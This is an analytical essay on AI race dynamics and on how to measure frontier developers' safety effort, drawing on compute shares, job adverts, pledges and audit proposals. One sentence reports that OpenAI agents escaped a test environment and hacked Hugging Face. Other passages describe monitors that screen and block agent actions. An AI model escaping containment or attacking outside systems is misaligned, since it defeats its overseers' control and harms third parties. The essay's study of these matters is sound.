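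The racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 6 percent. If a common rule may delay them by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

Gan chose κ, which sets how strongly a head start affects the odds, so that racing developers would put 50 percent of their compute into research. He did not measure it. The exercise therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain that share, given the other assumptions, but not that the real prize is that strong.

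Gan also models a requirement that every developer put 25 percent of its compute into safety. The developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent. This response is unrealistically large, because the developers leave no compute for customers. They can do so only because income from customers does not count in their payoff, so real companies would probably offset less of the extra safety. Even so, an outsider who saw only the safety share rise from 5 to 25 percent would overestimate how much safer the industry had become.

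### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's conduct is a more direct test, because the company once promised to accept delay. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

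Anthropic removed that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, kept that appendix.

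The company says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presents the revision more broadly, as a way to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company concluded that earlier versions had led to stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But it also concluded that they had not produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and that governments had acted slowly.

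The reported condition closely resembles the public-information race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. It is good evidence that competition limits how long at least one developer will delay for a risk it has recognised, because the company gives its inability to act alone as a reason. Competition may not be the whole explanation, since a company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold would struggle to keep a strict promise even without rivals. Mowshowitz, less charitably, thinks Anthropic had already altered some requirements when they became inconvenient.

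The change also concerns a promise about future delay, so it does not show that Anthropic spent less on safeguards. A developer could raise its safety budget every year and still refuse to stop training while a rival was close behind. Such a refusal may matter little for hazards that staff and software can control, but it matters much more if the only adequate response is to wait until researchers understand the problem.

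Anthropic has since described its position to investors in similar terms. Mowshowitz reads its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Companies have to warn investors about competition in a prospectus, so the claim is partly routine. But a company that believes this would see a long pause as a threat to its survival.

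### When customers prefer the safer product

The race models assume that safety makes a developer less competitive, but sometimes it makes a developer more competitive. Jensen and colleagues point out that θ may be close to zero or negative where only safe systems sell. Few people, for example, would buy a self-driving car that was fast but unreliable. In such a market, cutting safety also lowers a developer's chance of winning, so competition encourages safety.

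Jensen and colleagues mention in a note that even the car example has a limit. A manufacturer can improve the car through research, or it can let the same car drive itself on city streets as well as motorways. The second choice makes the car more useful but also makes safety more expensive. AI developers make comparable choices when they decide how much an AI agent may do without asking its user.

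As with safety work that pays for itself, this reply holds only for faults that customers care about. Competition could therefore raise a company's spending on making answers reliable and hold down its spending on safeguards against weapons misuse.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is a mistake even for a competitor that cares only about itself. It claims that people who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, overestimate the gains from winning and underestimate how much their own racing encourages opponents to race. If this is right, developers could reduce the danger without any agreement, by correcting their beliefs. But the argument depends on opponents responding to restraint, and the models differ on whether they would.

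Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer course. In Gan's race model, the response depends on the ratio of the prize to what each developer would keep without winning it. When the developers start level and one slows a little, its rivals slow too if that ratio is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. This condition always holds with two developers. With three, the ratio must exceed 3, and Gan assumes it is exactly 3, so rivals do not react to a small slowdown. With four, the ratio must exceed 8, and rivals speed up if it is below that.

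### Slowing down together

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield accepted in 2019 that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, but thought companies might solve this problem by cooperating. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two firms interested only in profit would cooperate without a government. In their model, each firm continually chooses its speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

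The outcome depends on how large that risk is. In a simplified case, full-speed development by both firms raises each one's profits by 10 percent a year, safety research advances at half that speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever development is ahead of safety research. Racing then adds only 5 percentage points to each firm's growth, so both earn more by keeping pace with safety research if the risk is above 5 percent a year. Even then, restraint may not last, because each firm could still gain by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that the only equilibrium is racing when the risk is low and restraint when it is high, and that either can persist at intermediate levels.

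The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond, whereas Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period. This difference helps explain why Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail, while Fudenberg and Koh think restraint can sometimes last. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may depend on what the firms expect of each other, so public statements could help even if nobody can enforce them.

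In this model, firms respond only to risks to their own profits. An AI system that destroyed the whole industry would be such a risk. A terrorist attack that killed thousands of people but left the developers in business might barely affect their profits, and racing would then be the only equilibrium. Voluntary restraint is therefore more plausible for a loss of control over AI than for many kinds of misuse, provided that the firms believe the danger of losing control is high.

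Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that breaks an understanding with its rival can build a larger lead if it can develop a better model privately for some months before the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually made the race they modelled more dangerous, but the teams in their model chose a safety level once and could not respond to a rival that sped up. Jensen and colleagues cite a third model, by Emery-Xu and others, in which publishing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

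Developers have started to ask for a joint slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits.

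A developer that would gain from a joint slowdown but lose by slowing down alone has good reason to make such a call. Bueno de Mesquita says in UChicago News that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company seeking protection from newcomers could make the same call, so the call does not show which motive a developer has. The steps it will take without its rivals are better evidence. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down on its own.

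The developers' first joint agreement after these calls was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and does not cover the speed of development. Gan expects the audits to lower risk if they lead to more safety work, but not to slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from arriving early.

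## What job adverts and announced budgets reveal

A developer that refuses to slow down unless its rivals do can still hire people to catch misuse, because hiring them does not delay a model. Job adverts are also public, unlike most of what a developer does about safety, so journalists and researchers read them for signs of what the company fears.

### Forecast or show

The Western Journal's opinion article *Anthropic's Job Openings Reveal the AI Threats Coming Next* argues that a company's payroll can be a better guide to the dangers it expects than its public relations. Its main example is an Anthropic job advert for a manager to build a team that detects work on chemical, biological, nuclear and other advanced weapons. The salary goes up to $455,000, which the article argues is too much to spend on an imaginary danger.

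The other view is that developers hire safety staff for show, perhaps to reassure customers and regulators or to attract researchers who would avoid a careless employer. Some of their adverts are openly about reputation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reported that OpenAI had advertised several jobs explaining its safety work to the public, including a "strategic narrative and impact lead". Earlier that year, Anthropic had sought someone to tell business customers about the "transformative potential of safe AI".

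A company can hire safety staff both to reduce risk and to impress customers. The Western Journal points out that Anthropic cannot sell more capable models unless customers trust it to control them. An analyst hired to impress those customers can still block a dangerous account. The motive matters more for whether the hiring continues, because a company that hires to impress an audience may stop when that audience loses interest.

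### What makes a signal costly

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem, in which an employer cannot tell which applicants are productive and all of them have a reason to claim to be. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. An amount of education y costs the unproductive worker y in effort and money, but the productive worker only y/2.

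Suppose an employer pays 2 to applicants with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement then raises anyone's pay by 1. If the employer sets the requirement at 1.5, meeting it costs an unproductive worker 1.5 and a productive worker 0.75. Only productive workers gain by studying, so the employer can use education to identify them even if the course taught them nothing useful.

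A costly signal of what a firm believes is an action that would not be worth taking if the firm believed otherwise. Suppose a developer gains $100 million in goodwill if outsiders think it takes a danger seriously, and delaying a model by a month costs it $500 million in sales. A developer that expects the delay to prevent $450 million of its own losses pays a net $50 million for the goodwill, so it delays. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would pay the full $500 million, so it releases the model. Outsiders can therefore infer from a delay that the developer believes in the danger.

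Now suppose that each developer instead advertises for ten analysts at $285,000 a year. Even if it fills every post, the salaries come to $2.85 million. Both developers would pay that for $100 million of goodwill, so readers can't tell them apart by their adverts. Changing a job title costs even less, because a company can rename a post without changing the work.

Delaying a release and giving up compute are costly for a real developer too, while safety salaries are small by comparison. If Anthropic filled all 32 posts that Axios counted in July 2026, at $285,000 each, the salaries would come to about $9 million a year. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The year's salaries would cover about two hours of that spending. Shares and other benefits would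 raise staff costs, but not enough to change the comparison.

In 2002, Microsoft took 8,500 Windows Server developers off new projects and taught them security, at a cost of over $200 million, according to The Western Journal. The spending suggests that Microsoft did not think its software was secure.

Spending and delays are limited evidence of how seriously a developer takes a risk. Outsiders can seldom see how a developer divides its compute, and a developer that delays a model because it lacks chips may say it is being cautious. A developer may also release a model without delay while sincerely expecting a disaster, because most of the loss would fall on other people or because a rival would overtake it if it waited.

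Announcing a safety budget costs a developer almost nothing. The budget becomes costly if the developer spends it on work it would not otherwise have funded, or if it would face a penalty for breaking its promise. Even when a developer spends the full budget, the budget's share of total spending can shrink as the company grows. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold each year. At that rate, a fixed annual budget for safety compute that made up 8 percent of a company's compute spending in the first year would make up 2 percent in the second. An outsider therefore needs to know what period the budget covers and, later, how much the developer spent.

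### The adverts of July 2026

Besides weapons, the 32 Anthropic openings covered harms such as financial scams and cybercrime. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its systems and strengthen its defences before it releases a model. The spokesperson added that the company names the exact harm in job titles to help recruit the right candidates. Anthropic says its safety analysts must be able to think like someone trying to evade detection. Meanwhile, OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000.

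Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* presents the hiring as the company's answer to them. On Spence's reasoning it is a weak answer, because the salaries are small for a company of this size. The spokesperson's explanation is more persuasive, because misdescribing a job would attract the wrong applicants. This gives the company a practical reason to describe the duties accurately, even though the advert costs little. The adverts are therefore better evidence of what the analysts will do than of how much Anthropic cares about the danger.

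The duties show that Anthropic expects some users to attempt these kinds of misuse and wants specialists to judge the difficult cases, but not that such attempts are likely to succeed. A company may hire a fraud analyst because fraud happens every day, and a nuclear analyst because one successful attempt would be terrible, even if it is very unlikely.

The openings also do not show which risks worry the company most. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei named biological attacks as the most worrying scenario. He thought an attack would probably not happen as soon as many people became able to carry one out, but he saw a serious risk of a major attack over a few years. Even if biology worried the company most, it would have no reason to advertise biology posts it had already filled.

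Anthropic had also begun this kind of hiring before July. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported in March that the company wanted a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and that OpenAI had a similar job. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) gives the pay for the Anthropic post as $245,000 to $285,000, the same range as for the nuclear analyst in July. The March advert appeared less than three weeks after the date given in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap for its passage on help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic probably recognised the hazard before that date, since it had been managing catastrophic risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, so the short gap may not mean that it responded quickly.

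These adverts are much weaker evidence about loss of control, because banning users does not help if the model itself is the problem. The developer instead needs alignment research, which takes compute and existing staff's time as well as new recruits, and it may need to delay the model. It can do a great deal of this work, or none, without advertising a post that names the danger.

The available counts show more openings for work on misuse than on alignment. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous website that collected adverts in May 2026, listed 48 trust and safety openings at Anthropic and 18 for safety and alignment. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, one analyst's survey of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, found that Anthropic had the most safety openings, mainly in its Safeguards team, and that OpenAI's alignment team was not publicly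 hiring. Neither count shows that developers consider misuse more dangerous. A company with more users tends to have more flagged accounts and so needs more people to review them, while its research team does not have to grow at the same rate.

### Sales, research and safety openings

Developers advertise far more posts in sales than in safety, though safety adverts attract attention, partly because their titles are alarming. For Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the career pages of leading developers in early March. Over the previous year, sales and related posts had risen from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both companies. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

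Much of the growth in sales openings was in technical jobs helping customers use AI. These rose from 5 to 11 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. The companies were devoting more of their recruitment to earning revenue from models they already had.

This does not show that they were recruiting fewer safety staff. Denain and Hutcheson do not report a separate safety category, and safety staff may work in research, engineering, policy or enforcement. The number of safety posts can also rise while their share of openings falls. If a company advertises 20 safety posts out of 200 in one year and 40 out of 600 in the next, the number doubles but the share drops from 10 to about 7 percent.

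Denain and Hutcheson also warn that openings do not measure a company's current staff. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet. One advert for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none. Some employers advertise jobs they do not intend to fill soon. Bernard's *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real* describes a copywriter who answered an agency's advert and was told to wait two weeks, then to try again in the summer.

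Comparisons between companies can also mislead. Google's existing sales staff handle distribution for Google DeepMind's Gemini models, so DeepMind needs few sales adverts. Research roles would therefore make up a larger share of its adverts than of Anthropic's, even if the two companies had identical research plans.

Counting the same company's openings over time avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's adverts, which it updated on 25 November 2026. A researcher could use it to calculate the share of openings each month that are for safety and security. It would be fairest to count each advert once, when it first appears. Otherwise a post that takes six months to fill would appear in six monthly totals, and trouble filling safety posts would look like a large safety effort. The researcher would also have to sort the posts by duties and separate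 misuse, alignment and security.

The career adviser 80,000 Hours has a narrower record that already covers several years, from its job board for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that the board listed an average of 63 AI posts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Over the year to early 2025, it listed fewer safety-relevant posts at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. Most of the growth may have little to do with developers, since nonprofits advertised more of the posts than companies did for most of the period. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list, and says it has become better at finding them. It adds that employers often want experienced people for posts they may never advertise, so a developer may be hiring even when it has no adverts.

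### Hiring after data breaches

Economists have used job adverts to study how firms respond to the theft or loss of customers' data. As with AI misuse, much of the harm falls on people outside the firm. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) asked whether firms that suffer a breach then hire people to fix their security or people to manage the consequences. They call cybersecurity hiring "substantive" and hiring in law and public relations "symbolic", and compare the two to a real burglar alarm and a sticker that only advertises one.

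They matched about 200 million US job adverts from 2010 to 2020 with public records of data breaches. Their sample contained 1,435 firms that had suffered a breach and 87,628 that had not. For each breached firm, they looked at the six months before and after it announced its first breach. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect of the breach as

(change at breached firms) − (change at other firms over the same period)

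Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect all firms, such as a general rise in demand for security staff. Bana and colleagues also adjusted for each firm's usual hiring and for seasonal patterns in its industry.

After a breach, a firm was 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in a given month, and the chance that it advertised a legal or public relations job rose by the same amount. Firms responded slowly. The increase for cybersecurity jobs was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 points in the next three.

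Several checks suggest that the breaches caused the hiring. Cybersecurity adverts rose by 3.6 points after hacking and card fraud, but not after firms lost paper documents or portable devices. Adverts for unrelated jobs did not rise. The main weakness is that adverts do not show whether a firm trained existing staff or paid a contractor. Bana and colleagues doubt that firms did much of either, because earlier research found that firms also spend too little on security software and equipment.

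Their data also show why a raw count can be misleading. Breached firms advertised 31 percent more cybersecurity jobs in the six months after a breach than in the six months before. But they also advertised 26 percent more jobs of all kinds, so cybersecurity's share of their adverts grew by only about 4 percent.

The jobs firms advertised after a breach depended on how much media coverage it received. When coverage was high, the chance of a cybersecurity advert rose by 6.6 percentage points, while legal and public relations adverts showed no significant change. When coverage was low, both kinds of advert rose by similar small amounts. Except for the very largest breaches, the number of stolen records had little connection with the amount of coverage.

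This result complicates the claim that safety hiring is for show. A firm worried about its reputation may fix the problem because people are watching. If AI developers behave similarly, they will hire more protective staff after a public scandal and fewer for hazards that receive little coverage. Earlier research that Bana and colleagues cite found that firms also avoid attention by timing their announcements for busy news days, and that this can cut the median listed firm's loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million.

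The small average response makes sense if breaches cost firms little. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) finds no evidence that disclosing a breach reduces a firm's revenue, and concludes that disclosure laws are unlikely to improve security through the threat of lost revenue.

Revelio Labs' *How Do Data Breaches Impact Hiring?* examined 48 of the largest breaches of the previous decade and found that companies often hired security staff after a breach rather than before. The sample exaggerates how often companies hire late, because it leaves out those that hired early and so avoided a breach.

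Legal penalties appear to have a stronger effect. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) examines two changes to British law. In 2015 the data protection regulator gained the power to fine firms without proving substantial damage or distress. In 2018 the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of a firm's worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

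Koutroumpis and colleagues used more than 5,000 of the regulator's actions to measure how exposed each industry was to enforcement. They compared highly exposed industries with less exposed ones in the same local labour markets. In the exposed industries, the share of adverts asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26 percent after the first change and by up to 52 percent after the second. The increase came from firms that relied heavily on data, and was larger among those with plenty of cash.

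These percentages are not directly comparable with the American results, which measure the chance of posting any cybersecurity job. But they suggest that many British firms could have hired more security staff earlier and waited until neglecting security became more expensive. The penalties also led fewer new firms to enter the exposed industries and more existing firms to leave.

### What an advert can establish

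Anthropic's nuclear advert of July 2026 is evidence that the company recognises the risk, because it publicly describes the hazard. The company could not later claim that nobody there had thought of it. Outsiders can also infer from the advert what kind of specialist the company wants and roughly what it will pay.

The advert cannot show that anyone took the job, that the share of staff working on safety rose, or that the analyst can stop a release. A long series of adverts would be better evidence of a trend, especially if safety kept its share of openings after public attention had faded. To judge whether the developer was spending enough, an outsider would still need to know how many people it employed on safety and how much compute they could use.

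## How much AI developers spend on safety

The most direct measurement of a frontier developer's safety effort comes from Anthropic, which estimated on 17 September 2026 that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track: how compute is allocated, how much AI research AI itself does, and how well people oversee AI agents.

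### What the 6 percent counts

The figure is a share of research compute, so it excludes compute used to answer customers' requests. If research used half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety research used about 3 percent of the total. The safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

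Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. The effect of this rule depends on how much research advances both equally. If such research used 10 percent of research compute, splitting it evenly between the two categories would raise the safety share from 6 to 11 percent, and counting it all as safety would raise it to 16 percent.

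Journalists have interpreted Anthropic's second figure, 12 percent, differently. Soni, Infobae and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* takes it to mean that AI-driven work made up 12 percent of all research compute, in which case it would not measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, combines the two figures into a range, with 6 to 12 percent of computing resources going to safety monitoring.

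Soni's reading is the most likely, since three separate news organisations arrived at it. On that reading, the 6 percent figure covers AI-driven research along with other research. If AI-driven research used a quarter of research compute, for example, safety received 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the rest. Safety's share could be higher in AI-driven research even if Anthropic's AI agents do not favour safety. Large training runs use a great deal of compute and count mainly as capability work. If most of them fall outside AI-driven research, they mainly lower safety's share of the other research.

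A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety uses 6 of every 100 units of research compute while a large training run uses 40. When the run ends and the developer moves those chips to serving customers, safety's share rises to 10 percent, even though safety researchers are using the same amount of compute as before. Anthropic intends to publish its measures regularly, which would show how much the share varies.

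The 6 percent is still a large amount of money. At the rate Epoch AI reports for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If half of that went to research, 6 percent of that half would be about $1.2 billion a year, more than a hundred times the salaries for the 32 posts that Axios counted in July. But 6 percent is a smaller share than in Gan's starting split, where safety gets 5 percent of all compute, or about 9 percent of research compute.

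Anthropic produced the estimate itself, but it plans to admit outside evaluators who would monitor such figures. Compute suits such checks because it is, in Anthropic's words, "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An evaluator can compare a company's chip records with the work it says the chips did, but still has to judge which of that work was for safety.

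### The other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable share. The nearest figure is OpenAI's estimate that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute use. Constantin (2026) reported the estimate in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

That figure is an overhead, measured against the other work, so it is larger than monitoring's share of the total. If OpenAI added 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of other work, monitoring would take 20 of the 120 units, or 17 percent. If it monitored only half of the original work, it would add 10 units, and monitoring would take 9 percent of the new total. Neither share is comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, which concerns research, because monitoring a model while it works can stop an attack without teaching anyone how to train a safer model.

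OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use in which a model had access to tools. Anthropic screens each action of its research agents before they carry it out. In August its monitors assessed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Both companies therefore use compute for safety every time an agent acts, and the amount they use will grow with the number of agents, even if neither company expands its safety research.

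Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a method for estimating how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) use for research and for running their models, on both their own chips and rented ones. Outsiders can use it to estimate a developer's total compute, but they cannot tell from the chips what research the developer is doing, so the amount for safety has to come from the developers.

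### One company, five answers

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard form for reporting compute, which auditors could use to verify an agreement to slow AI development. They would count research as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's reported rule, which counts research as capability work only when it serves capability at least as much as safety. A project mostly about safety that also made a model slightly more useful would probably count as safety work under Anthropic's rule but as capability work under Dean and Larsen's.

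Their example disclosure describes an invented company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for classifiers that look for misuse. Another 21 percent serves customers, and 7 percent is idle. The table shows how this company could describe its safety effort if all of its non-capability research concerned safety. The last row adds the assumption, which is not in their example, that a quarter of the capability research also makes models safer.

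| Work counted as safety | Total it is compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capability research | All research | 6% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | All research and misuse classifiers | 11% |
| The same, plus a quarter of capability research | All research and misuse classifiers | 33% |

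The highest answer is eight times the lowest, although the company uses its chips in the same way in each case. None of the answers is false, so a company can publish whichever makes it look best. A comparison between two developers is therefore useful only if both used the same rule. Comparing one developer's figures over time is more reliable, provided that it did not change the rule.

Dean and Larsen, for example, want companies to publish such figures every two weeks, together with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. Readers could then see what the company had called safety. Dean and Larsen also anticipate cheating, such as labelling capability research as something else or running it on another company's chips. They think that with further checks, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if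 a company tried hard to deceive them. That would be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research. But if Dean and Larsen mean 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is larger than all the non-capability research in their example.

### Staff and published papers

Counting people avoids some of these difficulties, because a person usually has a job title and a team. It also measures more fairly the research that needs more thought than computing. Anthropic warns that safety research may need less compute than training frontier models, so 6 percent of research compute could support a much larger share of its researchers.

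Headcounts depend just as heavily on which work is counted as safety. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of AGI and that departures had reduced the number to about 16. He was counting people concerned with the long-term dangers of very capable AI. A count that also included everyone who filtered harmful requests, investigated accounts or protected model weights would have been much higher, and it would also have been reasonable. Kokotajlo had left in protest, and his figures are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to OpenAI's staffing in late 2026.

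Published papers are easier to check, since anyone can repeat the count. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. That estimate covers the whole field, including universities, and most AI papers have nothing to do with frontier models. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers from three developers, but calculating what share of those companies' publications concern safety would also require counting everything else they published.

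Safety's share of a developer's published papers is hard to interpret because developers keep some research private. Suppose a developer publishes 20 papers on safety and 180 on capability, a safety share of 10 percent. If it instead withholds 100 of the capability papers to avoid helping its rivals, the safety share doubles to 20 percent. Developers have strong commercial reasons to withhold capability research, so the safety share of their publications could rise for years without any increase in safety work.

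### What Anthropic has told investors

A safety budget would cover both staff and compute. A prospectus is the natural place to look for one, because a company that misleads investors there can be sued. According to press accounts, a September draft of Anthropic's S-1 gave no figure for safety spending. In the draft, Anthropic reportedly called the returns on that spending unclear and warned that safety work competes with other work for compute and staff.

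Anthropic had filed its S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total spending on research and development, but not how much of it was for safety, so the filing may not show Anthropic's safety budget.

The reported warning about competition for compute and staff gives no figure, but it confirms that safety work takes resources from other work inside the company, as Gan's model assumes. The remark that returns are "unclear" gives some reason to doubt that safety work pays for itself, because Anthropic would have good reason to tell investors if the work reliably brought in more revenue than it cost. However, such warnings are partly routine, and "unclear" returns may still turn out to be good.

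### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known commitment to a specific level of safety spending. In July 2023 it formed the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over those four years.

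The wording fixed an amount of compute, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI's total compute grew. If that total tripled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would be under 7 percent of the total after one year and 0.7 percent after three.

By most accounts the team did not receive the 20 percent of compute it had been promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20 percent. These sources were mostly anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Leike's public statement supports their claim that the team was short of compute.

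In August 2024 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. OpenAI could meet this broader commitment with content filters, monitoring and routine testing, whereas its original promise concerned a single research problem. Altman did not specify whether he meant the compute of July 2023 or everything OpenAI had acquired since. OpenAI has until July 2027 to supply the compute it first promised, but it has not published the accounts needed to check either commitment. The 20 percent overhead it reported for monitoring in 2026 is a separate figure.

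The episode is the clearest case of a developer naming a risk and the resources needed to address it, then, on the available evidence, failing to provide those resources. OpenAI had openly recognised the risk, writing that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction.

### A third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They compared this with the companies' funding for capability. The fraction is best understood as a judgement that safety deserves roughly the same priority as capability, since they did not derive it from a model of risk.

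Anthropic's 6 percent is far below a third, although the two figures measure different things. If Anthropic kept its total research compute constant, it would need 5.6 times as much safety compute to reach a third. If it kept capability research unchanged and bought extra compute for safety, it would need almost eight times as much.

A budget also includes salaries. Suppose a developer spends 80 percent of its research budget on compute and 20 percent on staff. If safety receives 6 percent of the compute and a quarter of the staff spending, it gets about 10 percent of the budget. Even if all the staff worked on safety, its share would rise to only about 25 percent unless it also received more compute. A company that spends this way would therefore have to meet the proposal mainly by moving compute to safety.

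The main practical objection to giving safety researchers a third of a frontier developer's compute is that they might not have enough good experiments to use it, at least in the first year. Interpretability researchers, for instance, often study a model that somebody else has already paid to train. But this objection does not excuse every low share, since OpenAI's team complained that it lacked the chips to run the experiments it had.

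How much a developer spends on safety also depends on how safety is defined. Bengio and colleagues wanted research on a wide range of problems, including honesty, robustness, interpretability and testing for dangerous capabilities. The invented company in the table devotes 6 percent to safety under one definition and a third under another. A rule that required a third without defining safety would encourage developers to reclassify work they were already doing.

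### A benchmark based on the value of life

Jones instead asked how much is worth spending to reduce the danger. His answer of 15.8 percent of GDP a year depends on the assumptions described earlier, but he also uses a simpler calculation to explain why the amounts are so large.

Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people pay, or the extra wages they demand, for small changes in their risk of dying. In the United States, this value is around $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, people should be willing to pay about 5 percent of GDP in each of those years to remove it.

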